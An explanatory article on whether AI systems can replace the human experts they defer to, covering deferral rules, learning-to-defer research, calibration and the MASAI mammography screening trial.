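# Whether AI systems can fully replace the human experts they now defer to

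## What it means for an AI system to defer to a person

Many AI systems decide most cases themselves and pass the rest to a person. For example, a patient who is running out of blood-pressure tablets might ask an online service for a repeat prescription. Software checks the request against the patient's record. If everything fits, it renews the prescription and sends the order to a pharmacist. If the record conflicts with what the patient reports, or the patient mentions a symptom the tablets might be causing, the software sends the request to a doctor instead. Passing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called *deferral*, or *escalation*. The share of cases a system passes on is its *deferral rate*.

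AI systems outside medicine also defer to people. A driverless taxi that cannot get past a blocked road calls on a remote assistant. A customer-service chatbot transfers a disputed refund to a support agent, and a coding agent (software that writes and runs programs on its own) asks its user before it deletes files. Machine learning researchers call this problem "learning to defer", in which a system either makes the prediction itself or delegates the decision to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces learning to defer to 2018 work by Madras and colleagues. It is still unclear whether the deferral rate will fall to zero as models improve, and what would be left for the expert if it did.

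A falling deferral rate is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since a system that never defers has a rate of zero however bad its answers are. Utah requires companies in its pilot of AI prescription renewals to treat a handover to a person as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by handing over fewer cases, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Whether a system defers on the right cases depends partly on its *calibration*, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated system that reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred cases gets about ninety right.

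AI systems sometimes hand control to a person because of what that person owns, not because of their skill. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how OpenAI's web agent Operator gave control back to the user when a site required a password or payment details. The user is no better than the machine at typing a password, but the account and the money belong to the user, and a more capable model does not change that.

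### Four ways to involve a person

Deferral is one of four common arrangements. Under *sign-off*, a person must approve each AI decision before it takes effect, so the doctor sees every renewal. Under deferral, the doctor sees only the requests that the software hands over. Under *sampled review*, people check a portion of the decisions, usually after they take effect. A doctor might read a tenth of last month's renewals, for example. Under the fourth arrangement, a person watches the system at work and may interrupt it, like an operator monitoring warehouse robots on a dashboard.

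They differ in who starts the human involvement, and in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who starts the human involvement | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-off | The workflow, on every case | No decision takes effect |
| Deferral of chosen cases | The system, or a patient or customer who asks for a person | The cases handed over wait; the rest go through |
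| Sampled review | The organisation that draws the sample | Every decision stands |
| Watching with power to interrupt | The watcher | Every decision goes through |

The last column follows a distinction from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A required approval is a gate, since there is no output without it, while a veto is a switch the person can use to stop an output that would otherwise go ahead. In an influential scale of automation from 2000, the computer acts "if the human approves" at level 5, and the human has a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux object that the scale treats this change as one more step, even though the person's causal role changes in kind.

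Deferral gives the doctor control over only the requests that the software hands over. Those requests can't go ahead without the doctor's approval, but the doctor can't stop a request that the software keeps, because nobody is looking at it. If the software wrongly keeps a case, no one finds out until a later check or harm to a patient reveals the mistake. Reviewing a sample of cases can show that the software is going wrong and lead someone to fix it, but the patients in the sample already have their tablets.

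Sign-off is the safest of the four on paper, but in practice it is only as good as the judgment of the person approving. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong, and a doctor who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is probably prone to it. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's answer when it is right. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who approves everything without real judgment provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared person who monitors the system and can stop it may protect people better. They also suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. A doctor who reads the record before looking at the software's answer could have, but a clinician who has worked with a prediction model for years and has come to see risk the way the model scores it perhaps could not, and is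 a weaker check on it.

The phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to several fields: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise the action; and machine learning, where the person's answers become training data. A company that promises to keep humans in the loop could mean any of these, and they give the affected patient or customer very different protection.

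### The scale from A0 to A4

In medicine, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, set out five levels of clinical autonomy. Applied to the repeat prescription, they would look roughly like this:

- **A0, informational support.** The software shows the doctor the patient's recent blood-pressure readings.
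- **A1, advisory decision support.** It recommends renewal, and the doctor writes the order.
- **A2, human-confirmed execution.** It prepares an order that is ready to send, and the doctor confirms it.
- **A3, bounded delegated action.** It sends the order itself, within limits that people have set.
- **A4, adaptive autonomous management.** It manages the patient's blood pressure over months, adjusting treatment as readings come in.

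The level depends on who has the authority to execute the action and whether a person authorises the particular case. From A2, the software prepares actions that need only a release. The line between A2 and A3, which Liu and Liu call the delegation boundary, matters most here. Up to A2, someone has given explicit and informed approval for the particular order and patient. From A3 on, the system may act without that approval, though a doctor may have approved the rules, the list of drugs and the whole class of patients. This is *autonomous operation*, in which the system decides and acts with no person approving the individual case.

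Of the four arrangements, only sign-off stays below the boundary. Deferral crosses it for every case the software keeps, and sampled review and watching also cross it, however attentive the watcher is. A patient might reasonably describe all four services as "supervised by doctors", but in three of them it is possible that no doctor has seen the request.

Other schemes draw the line at the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition at the move from advice to delegated execution. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), Utah's draft law of November 2026 counts review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, and has the power to change or reject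 it. Checking a sample does not qualify, and neither does letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. The draft also excludes review by a clinician who has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A service can therefore have an approval button on every case and look like A2, but still count as delegated execution.

A level on this scale applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a model. The same software might be at A3 for renewing an unchanged dose and at A1 for changing it. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and say that a task may appropriately stay at A1 or A2.

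### Four meanings of "fully replace"

"Fully replace" has at least four meanings, so two people who agree on every fact about the prescription service can still disagree about whether it has replaced the doctor.

*Matching experts on average* means that, over a large set of cases, the system gets at least as many right as the experts do. This is the easiest standard to measure, and most comparisons of AI with professionals report something like it.

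*Matching experts on every kind of case* is a stricter standard than matching them on average, since a system can do well on average and still do badly on one group of cases. The natural place to look for such a group is among *tail cases*, which are rare or unlike the cases the makers used to build and test the system. A tail case can be harmless, such as an odd but safe combination of tablets.

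*Running with no person on any case* means that nobody approves, receives or checks individual decisions. People may still set the system's limits in advance and revise them, which Baum and Laux count as a separate form of human control. Experts also lose the daily practice that keeps them good at the task, which can lead to *deskilling*, the loss of skill at a task that a machine now usually does.

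*Taking over the expert's legal and social role* is separate from performance. A doctor holds a licence and signs the order, and the patient can question the doctor or complain about them. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision, bear its consequences and put harm right. It includes *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm. In Utah's pilots, a licensed physician's name stays on every refill, whether the physician approved that refill or only the protocol behind it. Software can therefore cross the delegation boundary while a doctor is still accountable for what it does.

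Software can do better than doctors on average without matching them on every kind of case or taking over their role. Suppose a service receives 10,000 renewal requests, of which doctors would decide 97% correctly and the software 98%. On the 100 requests from patients with a rare kidney disorder, however, the software is right 40 times and the doctors 90 times. A clinic that knows this will send those 100 to a doctor, so it still needs people. If the clinic works under rules like Utah's, a physician's name is also on all 10,000 orders, so the physician's role has not passed to the software.

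If the software handles all 10,000 requests, it makes 200 mistakes, 60 of them on the 100 requests for kidney patients. If the doctors handle them all, they make 300 mistakes, 10 of them on the kidney patients. If the software takes the 9,900 ordinary requests and the doctors take the other 100, the total falls to 150, with 140 mistakes by the software and 10 by the doctors. This is an example of *complementarity*, where a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It holds here even though the software is the better decision-maker overall. But the total of 150 assumes that the software can recognise the 100 requests, and that the doctors stay as good at them when they no longer see the other 9,900.

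Conversely, a company can take the last person off the queue while its software still performs worse than the doctors did. The absence of people on the queue is therefore evidence about staffing, but little evidence of the software's skill.

### Three expectations about where this leads

People who expect the human role to vanish argue mainly that once a system is right nearly all the time, a person who overrules it will more often spoil a good answer than catch a bad one. Ezekiel Emanuel, a health-policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes this case in a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* and in an interview with Southwick, *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026). The argument applies most directly to sign-off. To extend it to deferral, its supporters would have to show that the system also beats experts on the cases it would hand over, including rare ones, and with real patients. They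 would also have to say who is responsible. Emanuel grants that liability, regulation and payment are all unsettled, and he expects hospitals to need skilled doctors when a power failure or cyberattack disables the computers. His forecast therefore covers many tasks but not the whole role.

The opposite view, that the human role will last, has two versions, which its defenders tend to conflate. One is that people will continue to improve the result. The other is that a person belongs in the decision whether or not the result improves. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports the American Medical Association's position that physicians must stay in the loop and cannot be replaced, which draws on both. The physicians Parsons and Rodman hold the second version. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026),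 they believe that AI cannot accept risk or own an outcome, however accurate it becomes. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to learn to make sense of messy real-world cases, and bases his case for the physician's future on what physicians contribute beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Better models could refute the claim about results but not the claim about responsibility. Defenders of the second claim would still have to show that responsibility requires a person on each case, since a hospital is already responsible for its lifts without having an operator in each one. They would also have to show that the person's contribution is worth any resulting loss of accuracy, which is the question that Emanuel and a co-author put to Wachter in reply.

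On the remaining view, the answer depends on the domain and on how institutions arrange the work. Its main premise comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Liu and Liu's practice of setting the level task by task also supports this view. The view's weakness is that almost any outcome would fit it. To make it testable, its holders would have to name in advance the features of a task that keep a person on it, such as how easily someone can undo a mistake or how soon the mistake shows, and then show that these features predict where people remain more accurately than the model's ability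 does. They would also have to show that institutions can keep a person in place once that person is the slowest and most expensive part of the service.

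## How a system decides which cases to hand over

The simplest sensible rule for deferring compares the expected cost of keeping a case with that of handing it over. For the online service that renews blood-pressure tablets, let e_m be the software's error rate on a given kind of request and e_h the doctor's (m for machine, h for human). Let L be the average cost of an error, whoever makes it, and c the cost of asking the doctor.

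If the software keeps the request, the expected cost is e_m·L. If it hands the request over, the clinic pays c for certain and still runs the risk that the doctor gets it wrong, which comes to c + e_h·L. So the software should defer when

> e_m·L > c + e_h·L

Dividing both sides by L gives e_m > e_h + c/L. The doctor therefore has to be better than the system by more than c/L, which is the cost of asking as a fraction of the cost of an error.

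### A worked example

Suppose an error costs $1,000, a doctor's review of a request costs $20, and doctors get 3% of requests wrong. A review is then worth paying for only if it lowers the error rate by more than 2 percentage points, so the software should hand over any kind of request on which its own error rate is above 5%.

Suppose requests fall into three groups. Routine requests make up 90%, and the software gets 1% of them wrong. Awkward requests make up 8%, with an error rate of 6%, and hard requests make up 2%, with an error rate of 30%. The error rates for awkward and hard requests are above the threshold, so the software defers on both groups, which together make up 10% of requests.

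Over 10,000 requests, the software alone would make 198 mistakes and the doctors alone would make 300. Handing a tenth of the requests to the doctors cuts the mistakes to 120 and lowers the total cost, including the doctors' time, from $198,000 to $140,000. Most of that saving comes from the 200 hard requests. Handing over an awkward request saves only $10, so a small improvement in the software would make it no longer worthwhile.

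| Software's error rate on routine, awkward and hard requests | Groups above the 5% threshold | Deferral rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 6%, 30% | Awkward and hard | 10% |
| 0.5%, 3%, 15% (all errors halved) | Hard | 2% |
| 0.5%, 3%, 4% (hard group improves again) | None | 0% |

In the bottom row, the doctors would make six mistakes on 200 hard requests and the software would make eight. Avoiding those two mistakes saves $2,000, but the doctors' time costs $4,000, so under this rule the system stops handing hard requests to the doctors while they are still more accurate.

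Higher stakes keep doctors on the hard requests for longer. If an error costs $100,000 instead of $1,000, the accuracy advantage a doctor needs to justify a handover shrinks to 0.02 percentage points, so doctors keep those requests until the software has almost matched them. Once the software's error rate (e_m) is below the doctor's (e_h) for a kind of request, a handover makes the result worse, however high the stakes and even if the doctor works for free.

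The deferral rate is also a poor measure of progress. Between the top two rows, the software halved its errors on hard requests but still handed over all of those requests. If a company's deferral rate has stayed at 2% for a year, its software may be improving quickly or not at all.

### What keeps the rate above zero

Some cases would still go to people if people stayed much better at them than the system. Suppose the hard requests are hard because the record lacks something that a doctor finds out by phoning the patient. A better model reading the same record would still get about 30% of them wrong, and the deferral rate would stay at 2% however good the software became on everything else.

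How long this floor lasts depends on the reason for it. If the doctor's advantage comes from making a phone call, the company can build software that makes phone calls. If it comes from having known the patient for ten years, it is harder to copy, though a long enough patient record might give software the same advantage. People who expect deferral to last because of such groups should be able to name what the human expert has access to and explain why no machine will get it.

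Software sometimes also has to defer because nobody knows its error rate, e_m, which the rule requires. Suppose a new drug reaches the market and the clinic thinks the software is equally likely to get 1% or 15% of the requests for it wrong. The average is 8%, which is above the threshold, so the software should defer, even though there is a 50% chance that its error rate is only 1%.

Handing over these requests also produces the missing evidence, if the software records what it would have decided. If it was right on thirty checked requests in a row, the odds in favour of the 1% figure are roughly a hundred to one, and the handovers can stop. So this second floor on handovers lasts only where cases are too rare to provide enough checked decisions.

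The cost rule doesn't cover handovers that turn on authority, like the passwords that OpenAI's Operator left to its user.

### Learning the rule from data

For each new case, the software has to estimate its own chance of being wrong and the human expert's, because real cases don't come sorted into groups with known error rates. Methods for doing this go back to the 1950s.

C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters and could refuse to read one. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) credits Chow's 1970 paper with formalising the trade-off between errors and rejections when each rejection has a stated cost. Chow's rule takes this cost and the classifier's probability for each possible answer, and returns either the most likely answer or a refusal. In the clinic, the software would refuse whenever its best answer had less than a 95% chance of being right. This *reject option*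 is the cost rule with the right-hand side fixed at 5%. It involves no learning about whoever receives the rejected cases.

Treating the human's error rate as constant causes trouble when people and machines find different cases hard. Suppose the software has a 30% chance of misreading a smudged, scanned letter and the doctor has a 40% chance. Chow's rule still passes the letter to the doctor, so the clinic pays $20 for an answer that is more likely to be wrong.

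Learning to defer takes the expert into account when deciding which cases to hand over. In the version that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel published in 2018, each training example contains a case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The method uses these examples to train a classifier, which answers cases, and a selector, which chooses between the classifier and the expert. The training loss counts the classifier's error if the selector keeps the example and the expert's error if it hands the example over. For a new case, the system either answers or defers to the expert. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the 2018 work showed that accounting for the expert's strengths and biases can improve both accuracy and fairness compared with a fixed rejection rule.

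Mozannar and Sontag gave this a firmer mathematical basis in 2020. If all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best possible rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the classifier's best answer is. But a neural network can't train directly on a count of mistakes. Each answer counts as either zero or one, with nothing in between, so the count doesn't show which small adjustment would help.

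Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a network that chooses among ten diagnoses gets eleven outputs. Training raises the output for the correct diagnosis on every example, but raises the "defer" output only on examples that the expert got right. On a new case, the system picks the answer with the highest output. They proved that minimising the loss used in this training, which is smoother than a count of mistakes, leads in the ideal case to the same rule as minimising mistakes directly.

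That rule is the clinic's rule with c set to zero. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general loss, in which each handover adds a fixed amount δ on top of the loss from any mistake the expert makes, and notes that most of the literature sets δ to zero. The clinic's δ would be 0.02 ($20 divided by $1,000). Leaving it at zero lowers the threshold from 5% to 3%, so the software in the bottom row of the table would keep sending hard requests to doctors at a loss.

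Letting the selector hand over difficult examples without penalty also distorts training, because the classifier gets less practice on them and ends up weaker than it could be. Pugnana and colleagues saw this on chest X-rays. When they added a penalty of 0.2 per handover during training, ordinary learning to defer became about 3% more accurate at the settings where the machine handled 80% or 90% of the images. A clinic that trains its software without such a penalty may therefore need more doctors.

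### Budgets, partial answers and tired experts

Learning to defer assumes that the expert has answered every training example, gives a complete verdict when asked, and performs equally well all day. Work from 2025 and 2026 relaxes these assumptions.

With several experts, the training data alone can cost more than the system saves, since the standard methods need every expert's answer to every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that starts with labelled examples and a set of candidate routing rules. For each example, the algorithm picks one expert at random and then decides whether to pay for that expert's answer. It is more likely to pay when the remaining rules disagree about that expert, and it drops rules that have done clearly worse than the best one. The result is a routing rule that sends each case to one expert.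 The algorithm matched the accuracy of the standard method with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. The experts can be people or large language models. The saving applies only to training, so it doesn't reduce the number of cases that people see afterwards.

Staff turnover is a related problem, because a rule fitted to one doctor may not suit the next. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) give the system a handful of a new expert's past answers, from which it learns where that expert tends to go wrong and adjusts its deferral rule. They report that systems trained this way, with as few as 20 labelled examples per expert, quickly approach the performance of one trained on every expert's full set of answers. But these experts were simulated, and their errors were more regular than any real doctor's. Each was always right on,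 say, eight out of ten kinds of image and always wrong on the other two.

Pugnana and colleagues question whether the person should give a verdict at all. They describe a task with four possible answers, where the right one depends on two facts. The machine has only one fact, such as a pattern in the patient's vital signs, and the person has only the other, such as something the patient said. Either one alone can narrow the four answers to two and is then right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because the machine or the person must decide each case with only one fact. If the person instead tells the machine the missing fact, the machine is right every time.

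In the method called *learning to ask*, a model always gives the final answer. The method trains one model to work alone and another to use a person's input as well. A selector estimates how much that input would reduce the expected error in each case, then asks the person about the cases with the largest reductions, up to a limit such as 10% of cases.

In a test on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians, learning to ask did no better than deferral when the model received only a verdict of healthy or not healthy, but it raised accuracy by up to about 5% over deferral when the model received a probability for each of four conditions. These probabilities were the shares of physicians who had reported each condition, so the "expert" was a small panel. The model and expert together beat both the expert alone and the model alone only when the expert was consulted on at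 least 95% of the images, so this gain does little to reduce the human share of the work.

If this approach did work at low query rates, replacing the expert could mean that a clinic still pays people to find things out but no longer asks them to decide anything.

Expert performance also varies over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to about 72% in the late morning. The expert's error rate in the cost rule, e_h, therefore changes too. If the clinic's doctors get 3% of requests wrong when fresh and 12% when exhausted, the threshold rises from 5% to 14% over the day. The awkward requests, which the software gets wrong 6% of the time, should then go to a doctor in the morning but stay with the software in the evening.

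Mou and colleagues built a system that takes in the case and the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. It learns how that expert's reliability tends to change over a session, so its decision to defer depends on the time as well as the case. They tested it on labelling small photographs, using the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Compared with standard learning to defer, it raised the combined accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7% with the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by about 2 points and 1 point with the other two. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, although with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of the session, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

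Mou and colleagues also point out that the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it hands over. This becomes a bigger problem as deferral declines, because a system that rarely defers can't detect that a tired expert has recovered. They suggest occasional handovers just to gather feedback, which would be a small reason to keep the deferral rate above zero.

These experiments show that routing can work, but they are weak evidence about how long human experts will be worth consulting. Ramgolam and colleagues deliberately used a small, fallible classifier, as is common in this field, and set the experts' skill so that deferral would help. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue in their X-ray test so that differences between methods would show. In their hate-speech test, they generated each simulated expert so that the better choice switched between person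 and machine at least once. These choices are reasonable for comparing routing methods, but they build in the disputed assumption that neither people nor machines are better everywhere.

### Confident mistakes

All of these rules use an estimate of the machine's error rate, and that estimate can be wrong. If the machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, nothing triggers a handover. This is the main way deferral fails, and good calibration on average doesn't prevent it.

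The software reports 99% confidence on each of the 9,000 routine requests and gets 90 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole. But if 100 of those requests come from patients whose pharmacy has been recording doses in the wrong unit, and the software gets half of them wrong, they account for 50 of the 90 mistakes. Doctors would have made about three. Handing over those 100 requests would cost $2,000 and save about $47,000, but the software doesn't do it because it can't distinguish them from the other 8,900. Sampled review would be slow to help, since a doctor who checked one routine request in fifty would find only about one of the 50 mistakes, on average.

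*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated for a given division of cases into groups if its stated probability matches the true average within every group. Almost any model can meet this standard when all cases form one group, but only a perfect model can when each case is its own group. The paper proves that the part of the system that decides who answers must be calibrated on groups fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the machine is. The more specialised the person's expertise, the finer the groups have to be. The requirement becomes impossible to meet when the person relies on information that the system can't observe.

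A doctor who has known a patient for years is most valuable in cases where the software has no sign that anything is unusual. This advantage seems to be the most durable reason to keep a human expert, but the software can't tell which cases need it. The handover therefore has to start another way, for example when the patient asks for a doctor, or through a fixed rule that sends every request with a new symptom to a doctor regardless of the software's confidence.

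Nalisnick and colleagues, however, remark that if delegating well required a full description of how every team member behaves, a system with that description could make the predictions itself, and the team would no longer be needed. That goes a little too far in practice, since a system can predict that a doctor will be right 97% of the time on some kind of request without being able to predict what the doctor would decide about a particular one. Still, each improvement in modelling the expert brings the system closer to not needing one.

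Confidence measures can also become less reliable when the world changes after training. Doku studied systems that act only above a confidence threshold and asked when raising the threshold reliably improves accuracy on the remaining cases. It does so if no band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate than all the cases above it. This condition nearly always held when the uncertainty came from sparse data, such as when a film recommender had a new user, but often failed when the world had changed since training. On film ratings split by date, the condition failed three times when confidence was based on the number of past ratings, which was no better than picking cases at random. Someone who rated hundreds of films years ago would get a high confidence score but may have different tastes now. Measures based on how recent the data was, or on disagreement among several models, reduced the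 failures to one or two.

Training a second model to spot exceptional cases did not solve the problem either. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Doku's exception detectors scored 0.71 on the training data and about 0.62 on new data.

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, given a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, which is close to recognising when to ask for help. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of question but were less well calibrated there. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was very well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after its initial training, and noticeably less so after the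 further training that turned it into an assistant. Both results concern exam questions and models that are several generations old, so they don't establish how well a current model recognises its own mistakes. They do show that calibration can change with the task and with each round of training. A company that replaces its model therefore needs to measure calibration again on its own cases, even if the new model is more accurate.

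An agent that works in many steps can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still ask for help far too rarely if it applies the 5% threshold to each step instead of the whole task. Suppose a coding agent takes 50 steps and has a 0.5% chance of a serious error at each one. No step comes near the threshold, so the agent never asks. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the task is about 22%.

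### The MASAI mammography trial

A Swedish trial tested a routing rule on 105,934 women. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, it takes about 2,270 second readings to find one extra cancer. Most of those readings change nothing, so a score that identifies the few likely to matter could save nearly all of that work.

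The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination also went to two radiologists, as in the standard group. The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after first reading the image without them.

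The software put 7.2% of examinations in the top category. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the effects on workload and detection. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

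| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the trial's AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The drop in interval cancers could be chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three reports had overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never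 have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on overdiagnosis, since the AI group did not have more of the low-grade, non-invasive tumours that are least likely to become dangerous.

The trial changed both the number of readers and what they could see. Having fewer people look at an image can't by itself find more cancers, so most likely the routing reduced the work and the scores and marks on the screen accounted for the extra detection. A clinic that copied the routing but left out the marks probably wouldn't get the same results.

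The software used in MASAI can also make confident mistakes. In earlier retrospective studies of it, cited by Lång and colleagues, the top-score group included 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening had found, but only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore have scored 9 or lower, and under the MASAI rule only one radiologist would have read those images. Not all of these low scores were errors. Other studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers, so in many cases there may have been little to see.

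Invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, are worth monitoring because a good average can hide poor detection of one type of tumour. Screening with AI found 31 of them, against 40 with standard reading, while it found more of most other types. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that did not find unusually low scores for lobular cancers.

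A radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it tested going from two readers to one and can't show what would happen if AI replaced radiologists entirely. The software flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists were instructed to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. If the software had made that decision alone, about 400 more women in the AI group would have gone for further tests, on top of the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled in total.

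## Whether a human reviewer improves a system that outperforms people

The MASAI trial kept a radiologist on every mammogram. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that keeping a doctor on every case will soon make some kinds of medical care worse. They claim that AI already outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. They add that in experiments from medicine and other fields, once an AI is consistently better than a person, the two together do worse than the AI alone. They conclude that a doctor who stays to correct the AI's errors will add more errors than they remove. Owens quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI "will likely be ready" for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

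### The evidence in the *JAMA* essay

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies behind the first claim. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated Google's AMIE system favourably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, at 19.1% lower cost per case. In a 2023 randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

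The comparisons are less even than they look. The physicians in the Microsoft test worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The insulin trial had real patients, but software that can adjust a dose every day would reach the right one sooner than a doctor who sees the patient every few weeks, even if its individual decisions were no better. All four studies compare AI with doctors, so they can't show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's work.

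Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that a few recent studies still found physicians equal or better, and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. According to Southwick, the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that AI's superiority therefore "remains unproven." Artificial tests are common in the field. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, nearly half of which used exam-style questions. However, the published studies tested older models than hospitals could use today, so current models would probably score higher.

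Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look at evidence the authors did not produce or select.

Wachter accepts much of the argument, agreeing that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform doctors and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. They disagree about who curates the facts. Wachter cites a 2026 Oxford study by Bean in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were passing on someone else's case. One of them turned "the worst headache of my life" into a bad headache, which a patient who actually had that headache would be unlikely to do. The criticism is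 fair, though real patients also leave things out.

### When an override helps

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong. Let r be the share of those errors that the reviewer fixes, and w the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is e·(1 − r) + (1 − e)·w. This is lower than e only if

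> e·r > (1 − e)·w

The left side is the errors removed and the right side is the errors added. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer must overturn fewer than 2.6% of its correct answers for review to help. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. Emanuel told Southwick that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time are more likely to introduce errors than to find them. At that accuracy, review helps only if the reviewer overturns no more than one correct answer in 2,000.

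A reviewer whose habits never change will go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. For example, a reviewer who fixes half of the AI's errors and overturns 1% of its correct answers helps until the AI's error rate drops below about 2%. Below that rate, most of the reviewer's overrides are mistakes.

An AI that outperforms doctors may still make fewer mistakes when a doctor reviews its work. Suppose software that renews blood-pressure prescriptions gets 2% of 10,000 requests wrong, while doctors working alone would get 3% wrong. A doctor who fixes half of the software's 200 mistakes and overturns 0.5% of its correct answers removes 100 mistakes and adds 49. Together they make 149 mistakes, fewer than either would alone. The benefit depends on whether doctors know when to overrule the software, which a comparison of AI alone with doctors alone can't establish.

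The doctors' time may still cost more than it is worth. At $20 a review, checking all 10,000 requests costs $200,000 and prevents 51 mistakes, or about $3,900 per mistake.

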